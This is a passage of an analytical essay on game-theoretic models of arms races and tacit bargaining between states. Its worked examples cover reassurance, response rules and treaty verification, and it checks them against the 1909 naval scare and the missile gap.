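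These figures assume that A sees B's move correctly. With the monitor described earlier, which catches 80 per cent of buildups and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of periods without one, a fearful A would put the probability at 85 per cent after an alarm and 31 per cent after no alarm. Poor monitoring reduces A's reassurance when there is no alarm much more than it reduces A's fear when there is one.

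### When a rival misreads restraint

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, add false alarms to a stag hunt. State A moves first and state B replies. B always notices if A builds arms, but if A holds back, B may mistakenly see a buildup. Either state may be of a type that always builds arms.

Take the stag hunt payoffs used earlier, which are 5 for mutual restraint, 3 for building alone, 1 for mutual building and 0 for holding back alone. B should build if it thinks the chance that A has built is above two thirds. Let *µ* be the probability that B gave at first to A being expansionist, and suppose that false alarms occur in 10 per cent of quiet periods. If a security-seeking A would hold back, then after an alarm B should raise its estimate to

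µ / (µ + 0.1(1 − µ)).

This is above two thirds when *µ* is above one sixth. B should therefore respond to a single alarm unless it thought beforehand that A was very probably peaceful. If false alarms occurred in 25 per cent of quiet periods, B could ignore a single alarm for any *µ* up to one third.

A must allow for the chance that B will misread it. Suppose B responds to every alarm, and let *v* be the probability that B is expansionist. A's expected payoff is 4.5(1 − *v*) from holding back and 1 from building, so it should hold back unless *v* is above 78 per cent. If both states moved at the same time, the threshold would be 67 per cent. Moving first makes restraint safer because B can reward it in the same round, but this advantage disappears if B misreads restraint 40 per cent of the time.

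Acemoglu and Wolitzky then have the two states play repeatedly, taking turns to move first. If both can see when one has misread the other, two peaceful states eventually recognise each other and stay at peace. If misreadings are private, the states' beliefs can diverge. One misreading can then set off a long conflict, a series of conflicts separated by peace, or a permanent trap. In a trap, peaceful and expansionist states both build, so a state can learn nothing from its rival's actions.

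Kydd expected such tragedies to make up a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that these tragedies can remain fairly likely even when misreadings are extremely rare. But the states in their repeated game care only about the current round. A government that looked further ahead might accept a loss now to win its rival's trust.

### The price of reassurance

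In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other through sacrifices if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. The sacrifice has to be large enough that an expansionist state would not imitate it, but small enough that a security-seeking state can bear it.

An example with two rounds shows both limits. A security-seeking state has the stag hunt payoffs above, and an expansionist one has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each state thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the other is expansionist, which is too high for a security seeker to risk restraint in a single round. Each also takes restraint in the first round as proof of peaceful aims and a buildup as proof of expansionist ones. The table gives each state's expected total payoff from its first move.

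| First-round stakes compared with the second | Security seeker: hold back / build | Expansionist: hold back / build | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Half** | 2.6 / 1.8 | 2.4 / 2.0 | Both hold back, so restraint proves nothing |
| **Double** | 4.5 / 4.0 | 3.5 / 5.0 | Only the security seeker holds back |
| **Five times** | 8.25 / 8.5 | 5.75 / 11.0 | Neither holds back |

With these numbers, restraint reassures when the first round's stakes are between 0.8 and 4 times the second's. Below that range, an expansionist state will give up a small gain to exploit its rival later. Scrapping obsolete missiles, the concession that worried Averch, is unconvincing for the same reason. Garwin's plan to set aside half the American nuclear force would have been more convincing, because a government planning a surprise attack would need those weapons. However, the cut was easy to reverse, which made it a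 smaller sacrifice.

According to Acharya and Ramsay's *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (2013), Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) shows that states can use costly gestures over time to reduce even very deep distrust to a manageable level.

### Limits of reassurance

Acharya and Ramsay are less hopeful. In their model, the states are uncertain which game they are playing. It is a prisoner's dilemma if military technology favours attack and a stag hunt if it favours defence. Each state gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of the balance between attack and defence, and a higher reading means a greater advantage for defence.

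Suppose that in the stag hunt a state gets 4.5 for building alone instead of 3. A should then hold back only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that B will too. States with very low readings know that they are in a prisoner's dilemma and build. Suppose also that there were a lowest reading at which a state would hold back. A state with that reading would think there was a 50 per cent chance that its rival's reading was lower still, in which case the rival would build. It would therefore see at most a 50 per cent chance of restraint, less than the two thirds it needs, and would build. So no such reading exists, and both states always build, even when each is certain that they are in a stag hunt. In many versions of the model, letting them talk first makes no difference.

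The result depends on how risky restraint is. With the original payoff of 3 for building alone, A needs only a one-third chance that B will hold back for restraint to be worthwhile, so the argument fails and mutual restraint becomes possible. Acharya and Ramsay describe the endless chain of guesses about guesses as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions, and they think costly signals would often help.

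The deterrence model contradicts the spiral model's diagnosis. It assumes that the rival is tempted to attack and needs to fear retaliation, so restraint is dangerous if the rival takes it for weakness. Kydd (2000), in *Arms races and arms control*, calls this the hawk perspective and models it formally, because game theorists had paid it less attention than the spiral model or the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Glaser, in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), argues that both views overlook states that are both insecure and greedy. Concessions may tempt such a state and threats may frighten it, so it may be a mistake for a government to start by working out which of the two models applies.

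A reputation for never responding is also dangerous. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard, 2016) combines the spiral model with repeated play, in which states refrain from building partly because they fear setting off an arms race. In this model, a larger share of pacifist states, which never arm, makes peace less likely. For example, suppose a state in a repeated prisoner's dilemma values next year's payoff at 0.9 times this year's, and its rival either retaliates forever after one buildup or never retaliates. The state does better by building if the chance that the rival will never retaliate is above 44 per cent.

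Knowing a rival's motives might not end a race either. In the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), states arm at great cost even though they have no doubt about each other's aims. Paying for arms to deter a rival makes the status quo less valuable to a state, and each state has to consider that the other gains less from peace.

### Downs and Rocke's simulation

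A government can choose a strategy without knowing why its rival is building arms, as long as it can estimate how the rival will respond. In the simulation in Downs and Rocke's *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, State A assigns probabilities to three strategies that State B might be following and looks for its own best strategy given those probabilities.

A state's payoff in each round depends on both sides' new force levels and on how much its own has changed. A buildup reduces the payoff by an amount that rises with the square of the buildup's size, because very large increases are hard for industry and the political system to manage. Each state therefore has one best rate of building, whatever the other's force level. Downs and Rocke ran a base case and three others, each of which changed a single parameter. Three of the payoff formula's four constants stayed at 1, 1 and 0.5 throughout,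 while the fourth was 6 in the base case and 3 in a "low-benefit" case.

Both states begin at their best rate, as if the race had been going on for some time, so the race cannot get much worse. Downs and Rocke say a lower starting rate would have reinforced their conclusions. Under some of its strategies, A punishes B so heavily that A can end up building faster than its own best rate.

B's three strategies are as follows:

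- **Continuing:** B repeats its last buildup whatever A does. Downs and Rocke also call this playing deadlock.
- **Reciprocal:** B matches A's last buildup, which is tit-for-tat applied to amounts.
- **Cautiously reciprocal:** B compares A's last buildup with its own from two rounds ago. If A's is at least as large, B matches it, up to B's best rate. If A's is smaller, B builds an amount halfway between A's last buildup and its own.

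Suppose each state has been adding 10 launchers a year, and A adds only 6 a year from year 1 onward. B would then build as follows.

| B's strategy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Continuing** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Cautiously reciprocal** | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| **Reciprocal** | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The cautious B answers a cut of 4 with a cut of 2. If A overestimates B's buildup by 2 launchers, it will see 10 in year 2 and may conclude that its gesture has failed. Downs and Rocke included a perceptual bias in the simulation and cite psychological research on egocentric bias and on why people keep mistaken views of each other.

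To find the best size for an opening gesture, they calculated how much a gesture of each size would change A's payoff, as a proportion of the payoff with no gesture. A larger gesture gives a reciprocal rival more to match but reduces A's payoff more if the rival simply continues its buildup.

They then tested seven strategies for A against each of B's three. They plotted the results on a triangle. Each corner represents A's certainty that B is using a particular strategy, and the other points represent mixtures of beliefs. A strategy's expected payoff at any point is the average of its three results, weighted by A's beliefs. Different strategies are best in different areas of the triangle.

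A smaller example shows how this works. Let A's yearly payoff be

10x − 8y − x²/2,

where *x* is A's buildup and *y* is B's. A's best rate is 10 whatever B does, but both states would be better off at 6. The table shows how much A gains or loses over five years compared with continuing to build 10 a year. In the trial, A cuts to 6 and goes back to 10 in year 3 if B has not responded.

| A's strategy | B continues | B is cautiously reciprocal | B is reciprocal |
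|---|---|---|---|
| **Trial cut to 6** | −16 | +58 | +88 |
| **Lasting cut to 6** | −40 | +58 | +88 |
| **Lasting cut to 2** | −160 | +36 | +96 |

The trial is worth making unless A is very pessimistic. If B will either continue or reciprocate, a chance of reciprocity above 15 per cent is enough to justify the trial. The deep cut is the best choice only if the chance of reciprocity is at least 95 per cent when B might otherwise continue, or 73 per cent when B might otherwise respond cautiously.

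Bias makes A's decision much harder. If B overestimates A's buildup by 2 launchers but never builds more than 10, the gain from the trial falls from 88 to 24 against a reciprocal B and from 58 to 9 against a cautious one. A then needs a 40 per cent chance of reciprocity instead of 15 per cent.

Averch feared a rival that would cooperate only until its new weapons were ready, and none of B's three strategies describes this behavior. Against such a rival, A's early success would be misleading, and A would have to limit how far its forces fell behind even while B was cooperating.

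*Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (Downs and Rocke, 1990) extended the theory to many international issues, especially keeping treaties in force. Governments that have signed a treaty still have to decide how to respond to an apparent breach, and their responses affect what the other side does next.

### Comparing the three response rules

The table sets out how tit-for-tat, proportional and threshold responses perform when a state is unsure of both its rival's forces and its motives.

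| | Tit-for-tat | Proportional response | Threshold response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | One can start a cycle of retaliation that lasts until another error breaks it | The effect of one dies out, but a steady overestimate keeps both sides building | Small errors have no effect, but a large one brings a full punishment |
| **Exploitation** | Difficult if monitoring is good, since every buildup the state sees gets an equal reply | A determined rival gains a growing lead | A rival can build in steps too small to set off the alarm |
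| **Speed** | Replies in the next period | Replies in the next period, but only in part | Replies quickly to large buildups, but may take years to answer small ones |
| **Ease of recognition** | Easy if the two sides have similar weapons | Harder, because the rival must work out the fraction and the unit of measurement | Hard until the first punishment, unless the limit is conspicuous |

Recognition matters most when the rival is afraid, because a security-seeking B that cannot see the rule behind A's buildup may mistake a punishment for the start of an attack. A proportional response, such as answering 100 launchers with 50, gives B some evidence that A's aims are peaceful, since A accepts a disadvantage that an expansionist state would be less willing to accept.

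A's choice also depends on how it thinks B would behave. Suppose A overestimates B's yearly buildup by 20 launchers and makes no other errors. B may be an expansionist that adds 100 launchers a year whatever A does, an expansionist that adds only 20 to escape notice, or a fearful state that does not want to build but follows the same rule as A and makes the same error. Under the threshold rule in this example, A ignores estimates below 50 and responds to larger ones by building 100 launchers the next year. The table shows A's position after ten years.

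| A's rule | B adds 100 a year | B adds 20 a year | B is fearful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full matching** | 80 ahead | 160 ahead | Each has built 900 needlessly |
| **Half matching** | 460 behind | 20 behind | Each has built 160 needlessly |
| **Threshold of 50** | 100 behind | 200 behind | Neither has built any |

Full matching suits a state that thinks its rival is probably expansionist. Suppose A must choose between full and half matching, and B is either expansionist, adding 100 launchers a year, or fearful. If being one launcher behind is as bad for A as building one needlessly, full matching is better when the chance that B is expansionist is above 66 per cent. If being behind is five times as bad, because A's response window is short or an attacker would have a large advantage, the threshold falls to 25 per cent.

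A threshold response is best when A thinks that B is either peaceful or likely to cheat on a large scale, and when A's own errors are small compared with the buildups it fears. Half matching is safer when A suspects that B would build slowly to avoid detection but also thinks that B may be acting only out of fear. However, half matching may be too weak to deter a rival that gains a lot from each new launcher.

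If A is nearly certain that B will keep building no matter what A does, none of the three rules will change B's behaviour, and A does best to build what its own defence requires.

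## Whether past rivals observed and responded as the models assume

The models of tacit bargaining assume that governments misjudge a rival's forces through random error, steady bias or delay, and that they adjust their own buildup to what they think the rival has built. Two famous alarms over rivals' buildups are documented well enough to compare what a government believed its rival had with what the rival actually had.

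### The naval scare of 1909

Dreadnoughts were the most modern battleships before the First World War. Germany built its own to a published timetable, so the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, expected Germany to have no more than 13 by the spring of 1912. In late 1908, reports reached London that Germany had secretly ordered ships ahead of the timetable. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces how the Admiralty interpreted those reports.

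| | German dreadnoughts in spring 1912 |
|---|---|
| **Expected from the published timetable** | 13 |
| **Admiralty forecast in early 1909** | 17 |
| **Admiralty's worst case** | 21 |
| **Actual number** | 10 |

The reports of early orders were correct. Captain Herbert Heath, the British naval attaché in Berlin, confirmed a newspaper story that shipyards already had the contracts for two battleships due to be ordered the following April. Trevor Dawson, who ran shipbuilding at the arms firm Vickers, went to Germany to check. When the Schichau yard in Danzig refused to let him in, he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw workers laying the keel of a large battleship. In March 1909 Admiral Tirpitz, the head of the German navy office, admitted that he had promised two contracts early and said he had done it to get a better price.

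The Admiralty went wrong by assuming that ships begun early would be finished early. German yards took 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship, but the director of British naval intelligence thought they could do it in little more than two years. His department knew how efficient the yards and gun factories were, but knew much less about the late deliveries of armour and the hasty design changes that delayed the ships.

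The Admiralty had several independent sources on whether Germany had ordered the ships, but none reliably showed how long the ships would take to finish. Although combining independent sources normally reduces error, each new report therefore made the Admiralty more confident in a forecast 70 per cent too high.

Some historians have suspected the Admiralty of exaggerating the threat to get more money. Seligmann thinks it was sincere, because a senior admiral used the same figures in a private letter and internal navy reports still described the early orders as fact in 1913. He suggests naval leaders assumed the worst because they had caught Tirpitz doing what he had always denied. Admiral Fisher, the navy's professional head, wrote that "we must have a large margin against lying".

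Britain ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. In 1909 it planned four more, and another four that would depend on what Germany did. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, confirmed the second four that July in a speech printed in Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*Shipbuilding naval policy*, 1909). The forecast of 17 German ships was also four more than the original 13, so on this measure Britain fully matched a buildup that was not happening.

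Better information did not reverse the decision. In March 1910 McKenna counted 13 German ships finished or under construction, with four more still to be ordered (Hansard, 1910). The following February a member of Parliament asked why Britain would have 20 dreadnoughts in 1912 instead of 16 if Germany would have only 13. McKenna put off answering until a later debate (Hansard, 1911).

McKenna also defended the new ships by telling Parliament that restraint had failed. Over three years, Britain had tried to set an example by laying down only three, three and then two large armoured ships, while Germany had laid down one, five and five. This resembles the trial cut in the previous section, with Germany as the rival that keeps building whatever the other side does.

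German leaders may not have seen the cuts as an offer, however. The British government also wanted to save money, and Fisher had won his post by promising to cut spending. A rival has little reason to reward a cut that it thinks the other side would have made anyway. McKenna also had a reason to describe the cuts as a peace gesture, since he was now asking for a very expensive change of course.

### The missile gap

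In the summer of 1957 the Soviet Union made rapid progress with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and that autumn it launched the first satellite. American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) lists the forecasts that American intelligence agencies made over the next few years. The table's last row comes from a later intelligence estimate in the US State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

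| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| **December 1957** | 500 missiles |
| **February 1960** | 140–200 launchers |
| **September 1961** | 10–25 launchers |
| **October 1963, looking back** | 4 launchers, not counting the test range |

The forecast of February 1960 was thus 35 to 50 times too high.

American analysts could follow Soviet missile tests, but they could not see into the factories or search most of the places where missiles might be based. They assumed that the Soviet Union would build ICBMs quickly and steadily because it had the ability and a strong motive. The US State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* records that in August 1960 analysts still had not identified any launch site outside the test range. Their agencies nevertheless favoured forecasts ranging from 200 to 700 launchers by mid-1963.

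The Army's intelligence chief objected that the failure to find any sites was important evidence, and that dismissing it led to overestimates. Bayes' rule supports him. If the Soviet Union had 160 launchers at 20 sites, a search with just a 10 per cent chance of finding each site would have missed all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time.

Soviet leaders also encouraged the mistake. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, he told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power. In the models, a state that misleads its rival usually does so by hiding weapons, but a weak state may want its rival to believe in a buildup that isn't happening, even if the rival then builds more.

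In September 1961, after better intelligence arrived, the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) predicted 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and predicted about 250. In October 1963 the agencies put the number at 105 to 120, so the majority had been about right.

The first U.S. ICBM became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one, and the Arms Control Association reports that the United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. By September 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers in underground silos and 656 launchers on Polaris submarines, according to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). Much of this force entered service after September 1961, by which time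 the agencies had withdrawn their high estimates.

It is hard to say how much of the American buildup the false alarm caused. McNamara said planners had to assume a "worst plausible case" about both Soviet capabilities and Soviet intentions. A government that plans this way may build a large force even when its best estimate of the rival's force is accurate.

### Later forecasts that were too low

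American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too high during the missile gap scare, but the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter found in 1974 that later ones had often been too low.

The October 1963 estimate, for example, forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1969. A declassified intelligence paper on The Black Vault, a document archive, put the number at 1,527 in October 1972. If the forecast had been right, reaching that number would have required the Soviet Union to add more than 800 launchers in just over three years, or about 250 a year. In 1961 American analysts had thought it could add 100, or possibly 150, a year. According to the Wilson Center, an unexpected increase in the Soviet arsenal led officials to question the estimates from the mid-1960s onwards.

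An article in The New York Review of Books argued that government experts usually overestimated the Soviet threat, and that officials fuelled the arms race by treating worst cases as probable. Its examples included a false alarm about a vast Soviet missile defence system. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) likewise found that the United States seriously overestimated what Soviet ICBMs could do in the 1970s. Those who thought the United States was underestimating its rival can also be right, because analysts can undercount a rival's missiles and still exaggerate their accuracy, or overlook one kind of weapon while imagining another.

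For ICBM numbers, at least, the errors changed direction, so a constant upward bias like the one in the models of proportional response describes them poorly. In the earlier example, two states that matched 80 per cent of what they saw, and always overestimated by 100 launchers, built 236 each in year 5. If both had begun to underestimate by 100 in year 5, their buildups would have fallen to about 7 launchers each by year 7. A changing bias does less lasting damage in this model, but it is harder to correct. An analyst who responded to the missile gap by lowering every later forecast would have made the forecasts of the 1960s worse.

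According to the CIA's history, after 1961 the agency could accurately count the ICBM launchers the Soviet Union already had. Its remaining large errors were in forecasts several years ahead. In most of the models, a state responds to what its rival has just built. But a government whose weapons take years to build has to respond to what it expects its rival to have when those weapons are ready. In 1961 American analysts thought there was a good chance that Soviet leaders had not yet decided how many missiles they wanted by 1966. If so, satellites could not have revealed the planned number.

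### Looking for reactions in the data

Statistical studies of arms races usually look for the reaction term in Richardson's equations by testing whether one country's military spending rises after its rival's does, controlling for the country's own earlier spending. Smith's review found limited evidence that such equations stay stable over time. In a 1972 study for the RAND Corporation, Andrew Marshall looked at American and Soviet budgets and forces and found neither an upward spiral nor a well-documented cycle of rapid reactions.

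A real reaction could be hard to find, partly because domestic politics and economics also affect military budgets. The early German orders of 1908 looked like a challenge to Britain, but the previous British naval attaché, Philip Dumas, believed their purpose was to keep shipyard workers employed during a slump. If spending changes mainly for such reasons, responses to the rival may account for only a small part of the variation.

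Slow procurement delays the effects of a decision. Britain confirmed the four extra dreadnoughts in July 1909, planned to lay their keels in April 1910 and wanted them finished by March 1912. McKenna was not sure any payment would fall due in the first financial year. A study that looked for extra spending in that year could have missed the response.

A state that forecasts its rival's buildup can respond before it happens. The United States built up partly in response to Soviet missiles that it expected but that did not exist, so a study based on the true Soviet numbers would make the American buildup look unprovoked. If a state's forecasts are accurate, it may build at the same time as its rival, and a test that looks for one country following the other will find nothing.

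Poor data can also make a reaction look weaker than it is. Suppose state A responds to a fraction *k* of the changes in B's spending, but a researcher's figures for B contain random errors. On average the researcher will estimate the reaction as

k × V / (V + E),

where *V* is the variance of the true changes in B's spending and *E* is the variance of the errors in the figures. If the two variances are equal, a true *k* of 0.6 will look like 0.3. This problem was probably serious for Soviet spending, much of which was secret.

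A standard regression is also badly suited to detecting a threshold response, because it averages many years of no reaction with a few years of large reactions. And if a threat of retaliation succeeds, the rival never builds, so there is no reaction to measure.

Together, these explanations could excuse almost any failure to find a reaction. The statistical results are still evidence that the superpowers did not quickly and regularly match each other's spending, though they are much weaker evidence against slow or occasional responses.

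### The dispute over action and reaction

McNamara gave the best-known account of the arms race as a series of actions and reactions. In the speech summarised in the US Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he described an "action-reaction phenomenon" and warned that a heavy American missile defence would give the Soviet Union a strong motive to add offensive missiles until it had cancelled out the advantage. If he was right, American restraint might have led to Soviet restraint.

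In *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, Payne (2021) and his colleague David Trachtenberg reject that conclusion. They argue that critics have used the action-reaction idea since the 1960s to oppose nearly every new American nuclear programme, and that events have repeatedly proved them wrong. Their main example is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Its supporters expected it to remove the reason for building more offensive missiles, but the largest Soviet increase came afterwards. A Soviet arms control official, General Nikolai Detinov, later said the treaty had freed resources for the next generation of missiles. Trachtenberg also quotes former defense secretary Harold Brown: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

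The treaty is a less decisive example than it looks. New missiles take years to develop, so the Soviet Union probably didn't know the treaty's terms when it began work on some of the missiles that appeared soon after 1972. Brown's remark is also too sweeping, since the Soviet Union answered American nuclear cuts with its own in 1991.

Payne and Trachtenberg both held senior posts in the Defense Department, and their institute supports nuclear modernisation. They object mainly to the claim that the United States was driving the arms race, and they do not deny that reactions occurred. Trachtenberg accepts that the two sides' programmes affected each other, and Payne describes American programmes since the 1960s as reactions to opponents' actions.

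Gray (1982) takes a more moderate position in *Understanding the Arms Race*. He agrees with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but he describes each superpower as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's weapons. Tacit bargaining requires such close attention, though it doesn't guarantee that either side will reward restraint.

### Which response rules fit

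Britain's behaviour before 1909 looks more like a threshold response than tit-for-tat. It tolerated German building for several years and then reacted strongly to an alarm. If Britain had copied the number of large ships Germany laid down in the previous year, its three programmes after the first would have been one, five and five, but they were three, two and eight. But the alarm came from a forecast, and Britain set no date for returning to restraint. It was also watching the total size of the German fleet, because its concern was whether it would still be ahead in 1912.

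The superpowers' missile programmes are harder to classify. The Soviet Union had very few ICBMs in 1961 and over 1,500 in 1972, while the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. Those figures fit both a Soviet policy of matching the American force several years later and a policy of building a large force whatever the United States did. American analysts already believed in 1961 that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as they could get them.

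Neither case supports the assumption that governments respond quickly and in proportion to a rival's latest buildup. The cases do support the assumption that governments badly misjudge each other, but both are famous because the alarms were false. Buildups that a rival failed to notice may have left fewer traces.

Slow responses also make restraint harder to sustain. With the payoffs used earlier, tit-for-tat deters cheating only if the next period's payoff has a weight of at least two thirds. A government that gives next year's payoff a weight of 0.9 easily meets this condition if its rival can respond within a year. In the naval scare, almost three and a half years passed between the first confirmed report and the date set for finishing the extra British ships. Over that time the weight falls to about 0.7, and over four years it falls to 0.66, just too low for tit-for-tat to deter cheating.

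## When tacit restraint does better than a treaty, and when it does not

A treaty could help with slow and mistaken responses, because it can set written limits and provide for inspections. Some people have nevertheless argued that rivals do better without one, including Kenneth Adelman, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under President Reagan. In *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* (Foreign Affairs, Winter 1984/85), he suggested that the superpowers restrain themselves through separate but parallel policies, which would spare them years of argument over what to limit and how to check it.

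Downs and colleagues compared three ways to slow an arms race: unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation. The effect of unilateral action is uncertain even when both sides see everything. They give the example of defences that make each of a rival's weapons 10 per cent less effective. The rival then needs about 10 per cent more weapons for any military aim, so every aim costs more. If it scales back its aims by 5 per cent, it ends up with about 4.5 per cent more weapons than before, but with about 6.5 per cent fewer if it scales them back by 15 per cent.

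Tacit bargaining and negotiation both make each side's restraint depend on the other's. Supporters of tacit bargaining say it needs no agreed definitions, allows a measured response to doubtful evidence, avoids haggling, keeps inspectors out, and can begin with small steps that are easy to undo.

### Doing without definitions

A missile treaty has to define which missiles count and what a state must do to a launcher before the launcher no longer counts. O'Neill sorted twelve American accusations that the Soviet Union had broken its agreements. Six were mainly about facts, such as the size of underground tests. Two were mainly about wording, including whether a ban on "rapid" reloading covered a new Soviet interceptor system, and two more were about both. The arguments over wording could not have arisen without a text.

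New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, led to a similar dispute. To meet its limits, the US Navy sealed four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its Ohio-class submarines. According to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, Russian officials complained that the changes did not go far enough and that they could not regularly check whether the Navy had reversed them.

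But a rival can reward restraint only if it can tell what the other side is limiting. If the United States stopped building missiles but put more warheads on the ones it had, Russian leaders would have to decide for themselves whether that was restraint. A rival would have the same doubt about a sealed missile tube, with or without a treaty. Tacit limits best avoid this problem when they are easy to see or when both sides have already learned from an earlier treaty what to count.

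### Doubtful evidence

Reagan told Congress in 1985 that his administration would accept only strict compliance with every provision of an arms control agreement. For a government that takes this view, one ambiguous photograph can call a whole treaty into question. A state with no treaty can instead respond in proportion to how likely it thinks a buildup is. If it sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival has added 100 launchers, the expected increase is 30, and it can match half of that by building 15. If the rival turns out to have added none, the state has built 15 launchers it didn't need.

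Treaty members can also respond by degrees. The "whoops" clause of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty excused slight breaches, and a government can ask its treaty partner for an explanation before building any weapons of its own. An innocent rival would probably prefer a question to 15 new launchers, which it might take for the start of a buildup.

Reagan's officials hoped that better verification would remove the ambiguity. O'Neill's model, in which a more accurate test made each alarm less convincing, shows why it might not. In another of his examples, a better test raises the chance of cheating from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. The new test is especially good at avoiding false alarms, so the observer becomes more cautious about making accusations. The rate of false accusations falls by 13.5 percentage points, while the share of violations caught falls by only about half a point. The rival expects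 this caution and cheats slightly more often. Both sides still prefer the new test. O'Neill chose the payoffs to prove that such results are possible, so his examples are not evidence of how common they are.

Donald Wittman's *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (1989) also models monitoring that can always miss something. As a simple illustration of such models, suppose a state loses 1 each time it inspects, gains 10 if it catches a violation, and finds half of all violations when it inspects. The rival gains 2 by cheating undetected and loses 3 if caught. Each side could exploit the other if it were predictable, so in equilibrium the state inspects 80 per cent of the time and the rival cheats 20 per cent of the time. If inspections find 80 per cent of violations instead, those figures fall to 50 and 12.5 per cent.

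Harsher penalties can save inspection costs without reducing cheating. If the penalty for being caught is 8 instead of 3, the rival cheats exactly as often as before, because the state inspects half as often. The same reasoning applies to a state that relies on costly satellite searches and has signed no treaty.

### Haggling and bargaining chips

Rivals who both want a limit may still disagree about which one. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models this as a game with two phases. First, each state holds out for the one of two possible deals that it prefers, until one state gives way. Both then keep to the chosen deal under the threat that any detected cheating will end cooperation permanently.

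Let *x* and *y* be the yearly benefit that the first state gets from its preferred deal and from the other one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second state gets whatever is left. Each state loses *c* a year while there is no cooperation and gets *a* a year if it cheats unnoticed. Let *r* be the rate at which the states discount the future and Δ the time it takes to detect cheating and respond. A state that gets *z* a year from a deal will keep to it if

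rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)].

If the states do not settle at once, they can expect to hold out for

(x − y) / (r[1 + 2c − (x − y)]) years.

Suppose one deal splits the benefits 80 to 20 and the other 20 to 80, with *a* at 2 and *c* at 0.5. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the state with the worse deal will keep to it if cheating is detected within 3.3 years, but the states take 4.3 years on average to agree. At 5 per cent, they can tolerate a detection lag of 6.6 years, but take 8.6 years to agree. Greater patience makes the deal easier to enforce, but it lengthens the bargaining by the same proportion as the tolerable lag. With splits of 60 to 40 and 40 to 60, agreement takes only about 1.1 years at a 10 per cent rate.

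Fearon's argument only partly favours tacit bargaining. States bargaining tacitly can also hold out, each waiting for the other to cut first, and they will settle quickly only if one arrangement stands out. In November 2026 President Trump said he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), he said the Chinese had asked in return whether he would cut 2,000 American ones. The two governments had no draft treaty, but they already disagreed about the terms of a halt.

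Negotiation can also encourage a state to build or keep weapons so that it has something to trade away. Sometimes the trade happens, as it did after the United States began deploying intermediate-range missiles in Europe in 1983. Under a 1987 treaty, the two superpowers destroyed 2,692 such missiles, about two thirds of them Soviet. Tacit bargaining creates a similar temptation. A state that expects both sides to halve their forces can first build up from 1,000 launchers to 1,200, then finish with 600 instead of 500.

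### Inspectors as a military risk

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom limit their arms when doing so would save both sides money. They argue that fear of secret cheating only partly explains this, because a state could let its rival inspect its bases. But inspectors who can confirm that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

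In their model, State B can try to arm in secret, and State A can respond with war or a buildup of its own. Each attempt costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A still detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B admits inspectors. A can reward B for holding back, but it can offer no more than *S*, the amount the two save by avoiding conflict. A deal without inspectors is possible only if

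δ(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ δλG − k,

where *G* is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished. The left side is the reward that B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain.

Suppose the benefits in dispute are worth 20 over time. A conflict now would destroy 2, leaving A with 14 and B with 4, while a newly armed B could demand 10. So *S* is 2 and *G* is 6. If λ is 0.2, *k* is 0.1 and δ is 0.95, A must be able to detect at least 43 per cent of failed attempts. If its satellites and spies detect only 25 per cent, there can be no deal unless B admits inspectors.

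Suppose inspectors would raise the detection rate to 60 per cent. If B would still get 4 when caught, A must let it have about 5.6 under the deal to keep it from cheating, which leaves A with 14.4. But if the inspectors' discoveries raised A's payoff from attacking from 14 to 15, A would do better to attack. B therefore keeps the inspectors out, and both sides suffer losses from conflict.

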